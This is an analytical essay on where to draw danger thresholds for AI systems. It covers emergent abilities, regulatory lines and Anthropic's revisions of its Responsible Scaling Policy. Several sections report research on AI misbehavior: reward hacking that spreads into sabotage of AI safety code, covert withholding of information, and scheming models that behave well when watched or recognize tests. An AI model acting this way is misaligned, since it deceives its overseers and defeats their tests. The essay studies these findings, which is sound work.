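Even a clear natural break might be the wrong place to draw the line. Water changes abruptly at 100°C, when it boils, but it can scald someone badly at 60°C. The boiling point is therefore irrelevant to setting the maximum temperature for a hot tap.

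### Sudden jumps in ability

AI researchers have also argued about natural breaks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could barely add three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at that size.

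Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets 3% of answers right. If it improves steadily to 90% per digit, its score jumps to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring methods that give little or no partial credit.

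Later work didn't settle the matter entirely in their favor. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, even with smooth scoring, models did no better than guessing until their general error in predicting text fell below a certain point. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models many times with different random starting points. On some tasks the models split into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. The probability of learning the skill rose gradually with model size, but a single series of models could still show a sharp jump.

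For a judgment of danger, the scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticize is often the right one. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to shut down a power grid hasn't shut it down. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, a steady improvement in skill can produce a jump in harm:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
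| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Outcomes can jump without any jump in the underlying ability. In the December 2026 cyber range test, two models succeeded in every completed run and their predecessor never did. That result is compatible with a jump in ability, but also with no such jump.

The danger boundary should usually come before the point where outcomes jump. Suppose a completed attack causes a loss of 100, holding a system back causes a loss of 1, and each system makes one attempt. Releasing the system and holding it back then have the same expected loss when the chance of completing the attack is 1%, which corresponds to about a 79% chance of success on each step. When the harm is very large, the boundary belongs near the bottom of the curve, where testers would still see almost every attempt fail. They could find it by measuring the steps separately.

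### Sudden jumps in misbehavior

Propensities can also change abruptly during training, as several studies from 2025 found. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on narrow sets of bad advice, which made them give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In one of their models, the direction of the learned change to its internal calculations shifted within a short stretch of training. When the researchers amplified the learned change, harmful behavior also rose sharply at about that point in training.

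*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result in more realistic training. As the model learned to cheat on programming tasks, its scores on several tests of more serious misbehavior rose steeply. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time.

These findings are better evidence of a break than the jumps in ability are, because many behaviors changed at once. But a fast change during training doesn't divide finished systems into two kinds. A developer can stop training at any point, and a model that sabotages 12% of the time after the jump still differs from one that does so 2% or 60% of the time. A researcher would have to compare many independently trained models to find out whether intermediate rates are rare.

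### Whether scheming is a distinct kind

*Scheming* is probably the best candidate for a real kind. A scheming AI hides its aims from the people who control it and behaves well so it can pursue those aims later. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether ordinary training could produce systems that do this to gain power.

The argument for treating schemers as a distinct kind of system is that they have a different reason for behaving well. A clumsy system that sometimes does harm will probably do some under test, and a more harmful one will do more. A competent schemer behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching, so its test results can match those of a harmless system, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. Punishing visible misbehavior should improve the clumsy system, but it could teach the schemer to hide better. If such a system exists, placing it on the same scale as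 the others, a little beyond the clumsiest, would be misleading.

The case for degrees is that each part of the definition can vary. A system might have hidden aims only in some situations, act on them rarely, or conceal them badly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often OpenAI models took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information they should have reported. Special training lowered the rate for o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It is hard to say which side of a sharp line 0.4% would fall on. The researchers also found that some of the improvement might have come from models getting better at recognizing tests, which would worry someone who thinks systems with hidden aims are a distinct kind.

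Both sides could be right, since a motive could be present or absent while the skill and opportunity to act on it vary by degree. The covert-action rates fit the graded view, but they measure behavior, and the argument for a difference in kind is about what causes it.

Scheming and danger would still have different boundaries. A schemer too weak to do damage has a negative net loss, and a system without hidden aims can be very dangerous if a criminal uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's latest voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has a threshold for sabotage that doesn't depend on detecting a motive. The threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage if they had that goal. This seems sensible, because evaluators can check access and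 ability more easily than motives.

### Lines that people have drawn

No natural line separates dangerous AI systems from safe ones, so people have to choose where to draw it. Ziosi and colleagues put this choice in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone analyzes a particular system. The lines in use are based on different measures and vary in strictness.

| Rule | What it measures | Where the line is |
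|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from one incident | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| EU AI Act | Computation used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| UK nuclear safety targets | Yearly chance of a serious accident | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |

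SB 53, which California passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm on this scale, in any of several listed ways, such as an AI model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least 40 times as high in casualties and 200 times as high in money, if "thousands" and "hundreds" mean at least two of each. Both rules imply a rough exchange rate between casualties and money. California's is about $20 million per casualty, and OpenAI's could be five times that or more, depending on the exact numbers meant by "thousands" and "hundreds".

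Both lines classify incidents rather than systems. Neither is therefore a danger boundary where net loss is zero. Nearly any system has some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so the rule needs to specify how large a chance is too large. The phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves that to judgment. Jackson and colleagues say that SB 53 and the EU's rules call for assessments of large-scale risks but leave the methods largely undefined.

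Companies' own policies also often fail to define how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards slip across the industry. Some of these policies have changed since, so the 2025 scores may not reflect the current versions.

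The EU's AI Act draws the line at 10²⁵ training operations. A general-purpose model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so there is little argument about which side a model is on. But computation is only loosely related to harm, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms are worth 2.8 times as much computation each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model at the EU's line with about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth as many. The European Commission can move the line and can also classify models below it as posing systemic risk.

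A low, imprecise line is easier to defend when crossing it has minor consequences. The developer of a model above the EU's line has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model from theft. These duties cost far less than keeping a model off the market, so the break-even point for imposing them is lower, and the same line would be a poor choice for a ban.

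Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation draws two lines for the yearly chance that a facility has an accident giving someone outside the site a radiation dose above 1,000 millisieverts, enough to cause radiation sickness. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* set the upper level at 1 in 10,000 and the lower at 1 in a million. The regulator expects a new plant to be below the upper level. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That legal duty continues below the lower level, but inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements there.

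These two lines resemble the two cutoffs on expected loss that separate releasing a system, adding safeguards and holding it back. The middle band also works like adjustable safeguards, since the operator's effort depends on how much risk remains. The acceptable frequency depends on the size of the accident. For doses between 100 and 1,000 millisieverts, both levels are ten times higher. The danger boundary is therefore closer to a curve of harm against probability than to a point, and it would also be a curve if people cared about harm multiplied by probability.

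AI regulators can't simply copy the nuclear approach. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often rare accidents will happen from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but Jackson and colleagues explain that such methods assume people can list the ways a system might fail. AI regulators could still use the basic arrangement of two lines with a band between them, because it doesn't depend on knowing the failure rates of parts.

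Some people argue for absolute prohibitions instead. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of AI "red lines" to treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which rest on the claim that certain risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. In terms of net loss, this assumes that the loss from crossing the line is larger than any plausible benefit. That assumption is reasonable for a system that would help nearly anyone make a pandemic virus, but less obviously so for skills that defenders also need, such as finding software flaws.

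### The redrafting of Anthropic's AI research threshold

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company is concerned that AI could improve so quickly that other dangers would develop faster than people could prepare for them. Speed is a matter of degree, and Anthropic described the threshold in at least four ways between May 2025 and July 2026.

Version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, has two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The upper one is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress, meaning that the effective computation of the world's most capable model grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Effective computation counts better algorithms as extra computing power.

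Anthropic estimated the average gain at 35 times per year, the product of 4.2 times as much computing power, algorithms 2.8 times as efficient and a factor of 3 from improvements after training. Two years at that rate gives 35², or roughly 1,000. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate, so the line is much less precise than the definition makes it look. A factor of 2 would have put the line at about 550, and a factor of 4 at about 2,200.

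In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower, entry-level line, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), published two weeks later, drops that line and keeps a single threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

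Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are substantially different, because researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress. It also added a separate criterion, which its models would meet if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of what those employees cost.

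Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 average to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and it required that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling. This excludes a doubling that comes only from hiring more people or buying more computers. But the new baseline is harder to measure, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

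Version 3.4, in force since July 8, requires the pace to be double the expected pace and also double the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has seen without AI's help. Anthropic made the change to exclude cases where progress would otherwise be slowing and AI only keeps it steady, because such a trend might continue without accelerating. In its notes on the change, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

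Four invented cases show how much the wording matters. The average pace from 2018 to 2024 is 1, and the fastest sustained pace without AI's help is 1.5. The table leaves out the possibility of replacing all the researchers.

| What happens | Pace | Pace without AI | 2.2 (upper line) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More staff and computers | 2.2 | 2.0 | Crossed | Probably not | Not crossed | Not crossed |
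| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1.0 | 0.5 | Not crossed | Not crossed | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |
| AI doubles an ordinary pace | 2.4 | 1.2 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| AI doubles a fast pace | 3.2 | 1.5 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

All the versions agree on the most extreme case but differ on the others. Each change has a sensible reason, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a list of changes with explanations. Stelling and colleagues found that without one, outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a weaker commitment.

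### How Anthropic crossed the line

Anthropic soon had to apply the new wording, and in August 2026 it said that the pace hadn't doubled yet, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, then reviewed the evidence with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed.

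*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the numbers in Anthropic's private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers at both organizations who worked on the question leaned toward thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by then.

In the fall, METR also made a broader estimate, reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison uses yet another baseline, so it doesn't directly resolve the question in Anthropic's policy, but a range that wide makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 meaningless.

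On November 10, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace. The policy allows this because its wording covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold, although it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The danger in this case is therefore a trend inside a company, which no test of one model could detect.

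Allowing forecasts makes sense because a new model's scores can show faster progress only after the research that produced the model is over. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

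The response to crossing the line has also changed. In version 2.2, crossing the upper line required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop a government from stealing the model. Version 3.4 instead lists company plans, including ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development and externally reviewed reports. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. It promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead or when all the relevant competitors have strong protections of their own.

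The rule of zero net loss sets a lower boundary for a less demanding response. Anthropic mostly raised its boundary, removing the entry-level threshold and making the remaining one harder to cross through acceleration. The company could reasonably answer that it now publishes regular risk reports whether or not a model crosses this threshold, and that the sabotage threshold covers some of the same danger earlier. Version 3.4 also mentions that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding responses might be sensible. That would fit the theory better, because each response would have its own boundary.

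It also matters who draws the line. Anthropic wrote this one, revised it and decided when it had been crossed, and Anthropic will bear the cost of crossing it. The company itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. An outside body could weigh harms that the company has little financial reason to consider, but it would need access to the evidence that METR couldn't publish.

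### When the exact place is arbitrary

No one can explain why California's line is at 50 people and not 45 or 60. Philosophers call a category *vague* if it has clear cases on both sides and no sharp boundary between them, as with "tall" or "bald". "Dangerous" is also vague, so any precise line will seem arbitrary to someone whose system is just on the wrong side.

The line is still useful when its best position is uncertain, because having it in the right region matters much more than finding the best point within that region. Suppose nobody knows whether holding a system back has a loss of 1 or 3, so the right boundary could be anywhere between them. If a regulator picks 2, a mistake on a system whose danger is known loses at most 1 unit more than necessary. This happens if the true loss from holding back is 1 and the regulator releases a system just below the line, or if it is 3 and the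 regulator holds back a system just above the line. Releasing a severe system by mistake would lose at least 97 units more than necessary.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a line far from zero net loss. If the regulator set the line at a loss of 50 when holding a system back has a loss of 1, a system with a loss of 49 would count as safe, and releasing it would lose 48 units more than holding it back.

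A precise line also encourages people to stop just short of it. A developer might train a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below the EU's line, or argue that its pace of progress has risen by a factor of 1.97. Moving the line each time this happens would create a different problem. Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AI companies will change or ignore a threshold when they cross it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's November announcement is some evidence against this, since the company declared that it had crossed a line when it could have kept arguing about whether it had. Mowshowitz would like companies to honor their thresholds even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. Doing so will sometimes mean holding back a harmless system, but a threshold can't restrain a company that changes it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

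## A verdict or a graded report

When Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its AI research threshold, it gave them a verdict. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before was closer to a *graded report*, which gives the probabilities of the possible states and leaves the decision to the reader. An evaluator testing a system for someone else has to choose between the two.

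### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science argued about this choice in the 1950s. In 1953, Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't do their job without making value judgments. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is as likely to contain live virus as a batch of roller-skate bearings is to be defective. We might accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad vaccine would do much more harm. In the two-hypothesis model, this means nobody can set an evidence cutoff without knowing the losses.

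Jeffrey replied three years later. He agreed that the decision depends on the losses, but thought this was a reason for scientists not to accept or reject hypotheses at all. The hypothesis that the vaccine is free of live virus doesn't specify what the vaccine will be used for. Most people would assume it is for children, but a vet might want it for pet monkeys. Evidence strong enough to justify giving it to the monkeys could be too weak to justify giving it to children.

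Suppose the batch has a 1% chance of containing live virus. Leaving a child or a monkey unvaccinated has a loss of 5, while giving live virus has a loss of 1,000 for a child and 100 for a monkey. Vaccinating a child then has an expected loss of 10, so the doctor should refuse the batch. Vaccinating a monkey has an expected loss of 1, so the vet should use it. If the scientist rejects the hypothesis to protect the children, a vet who follows that verdict adds 4 to the expected loss for each monkey. If the scientist accepts it, a doctor who follows that verdict adds 5 for each child.

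According to Jeffrey, the scientist can avoid this either by telling both of them that the probability is 1% or by making a separate recommendation for each use. Separate recommendations require a list of the uses, but Jeffrey pointed out that a scientific law bears on many decisions with very different stakes. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are hard to list for much the same reason.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and must have judged the evidence for that number strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the strongest against his view and might even be fatal to it, but he didn't think it could save the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

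Jeffrey's answer works well for beliefs. Someone can be willing to bet at 99 to 1 without first accepting a statement about how confident they are. The answer works less well for a published report, because the evaluator has to choose a prior, decide when to stop testing and report a number. Some of those choices should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, an evaluator should spend longer testing whether a system helps with pathogens than whether it tells rude jokes. So Rudner was right that value judgments don't disappear.

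However, they do much less damage in a probability than in a verdict. If the scientist reports 1% when the evidence supports 2%, the doctor and the vet still make the right decisions, and the error matters only to someone whose break-even point lies between the two numbers. An evaluator who is unsure of the probability can also average over the possibilities. If 0.5% and 1.5% seem equally plausible, 1% is the right number for a decision that someone has to make today. The spread is worth reporting too, because it helps show whether to do more testing.

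### What a verdict leaves out

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that processing a report, by calculation or by adding random noise, cannot make it more useful without new information about the system. This holds for every decision maker, whatever their losses, priors and available responses. A yes-or-no verdict calculated from a graded report is therefore never more useful than the graded report.

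This half of the theorem is easy to see, because anyone with the graded report can calculate the verdict and then do whatever they would have done with the verdict alone. The harder half is the converse, that if we can't produce one report from the other in this way, some possible decision maker would do better with the report we can't produce.

Whether a verdict loses useful information depends on who uses it. Suppose regulators in two countries rely on the same evaluator in the running example, and each can only release a system or hold it back. Holding a system back has a loss of 1 in the first country, as before, but only 0.5 in the second, where people have good older systems to fall back on. The expected loss from releasing is 0.69 after result A, 1.25 after B and 0.15 after C. The first regulator should therefore hold systems back only after B, and the second after either A or B.

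| What the evaluator reports | Total loss, first country | Total loss, second country |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold back" after B only | 5,950 | 4,080 |
| "Hold back" after A or B | 6,685 | 3,628 |
| Probabilities of all three states | 5,950 | 3,628 |

No single verdict is best for both countries. If the evaluator worked only for the first, the verdict in the top row would be enough, because it contains everything that regulator needs. A recommendation can be as good as a full report when it is for a single client choosing between two responses and the evaluator knows the client's losses.

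The verdict is no longer as good as the probabilities if the client's options change. Suppose the first regulator can now require the safeguards that remove 80% of the harm at a cost of 0.3. With the probabilities, it would require the safeguards after A and B, and the total loss would fall to about 3,670. With only the old verdict, it can't tell A from C, and the lowest total loss it can achieve is 4,270.

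Jeffrey's single probability is enough for the vaccine because there are only two states. An AI evaluator would have to report the probability of each level of severity, because the probability of danger alone leads to the wrong decision after result B.

### The case for fixed lines

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the report is honest and that its reader will make the best decision. People who favor fixed thresholds worry that neither will be true when a company is about to release a product.

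Suppose a developer gets result B a week before a planned release. The expected loss from releasing is 1.25, so it should hold the system back. Then a staff member argues that a severe system would cause a loss of 78 instead of 100. This lowers the expected loss to 0.99, and the release can go ahead. The argument might be correct, but estimates of such harms are so rough that no one could easily tell an honest correction from an excuse. A developer that had promised in advance to hold back any system with result B would find it much harder to justify a release this way.

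Such a promise is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a test produced result B and whether the developer released the system anyway, and a law can set a fine for doing so. It would be very hard to prove in court that a company's expected loss should have been 1.25 and not 0.99.

Fixed lines can also make people prepare earlier. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 partly to force itself to build safeguards before it needed them. The policy consisted of *if-then commitments* to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. Anthropic says this worked for chemical and biological weapons, where it pushed the company to build better *classifiers*, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and nobody can observe what it would have built without one, but the safeguards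 exist. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also followed with similar policies within months of Anthropic's.

A line that nobody can ever move would cause trouble too, because, as Mowshowitz points out, companies would never dare to set strict rules if they could never loosen them. He accepts that companies will sometimes have good evidence for a looser rule, but wants them to meet a much higher standard when the change affects a model about to cross the line. One way would be to apply any looser rule only to models whose development starts after the change.

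Outsiders can check a fixed threshold only if it concerns something they can observe. The EU's threshold for training computation comes close to meeting this condition. Anthropic's much-revised threshold for AI research doesn't, and even with private data METR couldn't say for certain whether the company had crossed it by July. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report, read the public version of METR's wider assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A threshold does little to constrain a company if experts at the same organization can disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

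### What an interested party can credibly say

Another argument for coarse verdicts applies when the evaluator has a stake in the decision. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed what happens when an adviser knows the facts but wants a slightly different outcome from the person who will act on the advice. They showed that the adviser can credibly say only which of a few broad categories the truth falls into.

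To see why, suppose a system's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows where it is. A regulator sets the strictness of the safeguards equal to the danger it expects. The developer would like the strictness to be 0.1 below the actual danger. Each side's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the distance between the strictness chosen and its ideal.

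If the regulator believed exact numbers, a developer whose system had a danger of 0.8 would report 0.7. The regulator would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would report an even lower number. The regulator therefore could not learn how dangerous a system is from an exact report.

Limiting reports to two broad categories avoids the problem. Suppose the developer can report only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The regulator sets strictness to the average of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". A developer at exactly 0.7 wants a strictness of 0.6, halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which report it makes. Developers with more dangerous systems prefer 0.85 and those with safer ones prefer 0.35, so both tell the truth. They can no longer understate the danger slightly, and a large understatement would lead to safeguards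 they consider too weak.

If the difference in what they want is $b$, the largest possible number of categories is the largest whole number $N$ for which

$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

A difference of 0.1 allows two categories, and a difference of 0.01 allows seven. If the difference is 0.25 or more, the developer can't credibly say anything.

This result is consistent with Blackwell. An exact number would be more useful than a category if the regulator could believe it, but here the regulator can't. The result assumes that the regulator can't check the report and that lying carries no penalty. An outside evaluator with access to the evidence could make finer reports credible.

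The result also does not justify the capability thresholds that companies use. The 0.7 in the example comes entirely from the difference between what the developer and regulator want, not from the point where net loss is zero, so a credible category can still have its boundary in a bad place for making decisions.

### The motive not to declare a line crossed

If crossing a threshold triggers a costly response, a company has a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed. Suppose declaring a crossing would cost the company 50 units. If it stays silent and outsiders later prove the crossing, it loses 100 units in fines and reputation. Outsiders might have an 80% chance of proving a blatant crossing, so silence has an expected loss of 80 and the company should declare. For a borderline crossing, the chance might be 20%, so silence has an expected loss of 20 and the company would stay silent. It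 would declare the borderline crossing if doing so cost 10 instead of 50.

A costly trigger can therefore work well when the evidence is clear but badly when it is ambiguous. This can happen without the company lying, if it keeps asking for more evidence when the results suggest a crossing but accepts the evidence it has when they don't.

Anthropic's old policy would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause once the company reached the higher thresholds, which gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached them. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, that Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

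Anthropic's later behavior fits this explanation. It declared in November that it had met the AI research threshold, after the rewrite had replaced the most demanding consequences with plans it considered achievable. But its research had also sped up in the meantime, so the declaration isn't strong evidence that the less demanding consequences prompted it.

Grading the report spreads out the motive to understate danger but doesn't remove it. A slightly lower number still brings slightly weaker safeguards, but no single judgment is worth 50 units to the company.

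### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

The best evidence about how fixed thresholds work in practice comes from Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind and has explained in detail why it changed that policy. The original version grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to fill them in as it learned more.

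In May 2025, the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution. It had not established that its model had crossed the threshold that required them. OpenAI made the same kind of decision when it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

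Likelihood ratios help explain how this can happen. Suppose 99% of models that could really help make a weapon pass a knowledge test, and so do 90% of models that merely know a lot of biology. A model that merely knows biology is ten times as likely to fail as a dangerous one, so a failure is strong evidence of safety. A pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which raises a 10% probability of danger to 10.9%. While models were weak, evaluators could use the test to clear nearly all of them. Once every new model passes, they learn almost nothing from the same test.

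Anthropic's response shows that a company can act sensibly within this zone. The ASL-3 safeguards were a manageable burden, so weak evidence was enough to justify them. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it says its own uncertainty made the case weak. Asking governments to impose costs on a whole industry takes much stronger evidence than adding filters to one's own model, so the same evidence cutoff couldn't serve for both.

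A similar problem arose with the entry-level threshold for AI research, which Anthropic was finding hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 2026. If the model had crossed the threshold, the old policy would have required the company to write a detailed argument about the risks from hidden aims. Anthropic didn't declare a crossing, but it had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic thus did what the old policy would have required without settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

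This was possible because writing a report is a small burden compared with stopping development. If crossing the threshold had required a pause, it would have been much harder to decide to treat the model as having crossed it.

### From safety levels to Risk Reports

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the system of escalating levels for future models. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with nonbinding safety goals on which it would grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each Risk Report assesses the danger from all of the company's public models and from internal ones that could add significant risk.

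The zone of ambiguity was only one of three reasons for the change. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and its belief that no company could achieve the safeguards at the higher levels alone. It pointed to a report in which the research organization RAND found that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Those two problems would remain even if tests could sort models perfectly, so the episode is weaker evidence against yes-or-no thresholds than it first appears.

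The most controversial change was that Anthropic stopped implying it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. The company had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophes unless it had adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote had allowed it to weaken its safeguards if competitors didn't meet similar standards, but many people thought the commitment was firm, and Anthropic didn't correct them. In April, version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but a company can do that anyway, and the statement doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

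Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but became more positive as they studied it. They argue that if Anthropic wasn't going to pause, it was better to admit this than to keep the promise and later use the footnote to escape it, since that second course would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk. They also praise the Risk Reports for explaining why the company went ahead with a model and for covering models that it uses only internally. The August report covered one of these, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than the company's best public model.

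Williams and Freund mainly worry that a Risk Report is a poor substitute for a pause. A pause would have been a costly signal that the company took the danger seriously, and breaking the promise to pause would have brought public criticism and perhaps regulation. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything in return.

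They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and the company had redacted the report heavily. Version 3.2, from April, lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request a review. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust didn't request one for the August report.

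Outsiders have reviewed parts of the reports, sometimes critically. METR (2026) found in May that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, and criticized the rigor of the argument. The terms of such reviews still matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions, but they had seen only the company's internal report, not the evidence behind it. They expect later reviews to have different terms.

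### Grades in words

Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk". In practice, the summary in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rates each danger in words:

| Danger | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
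| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no probabilities for these ratings, but the section on sabotage does indicate the size of the harm that concerns the company, such as an increase of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

Ratings like these contain more information than a yes or a no, but they aren't precise enough for readers to combine with their own losses, as Jeffrey wanted them to. Suppose a reader thinks a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as holding a system back. That reader should favor release only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. In ordinary use, "very low" can mean 1 in 100,000, which would favor release, or 1 in 1,000, which would favor holding back.

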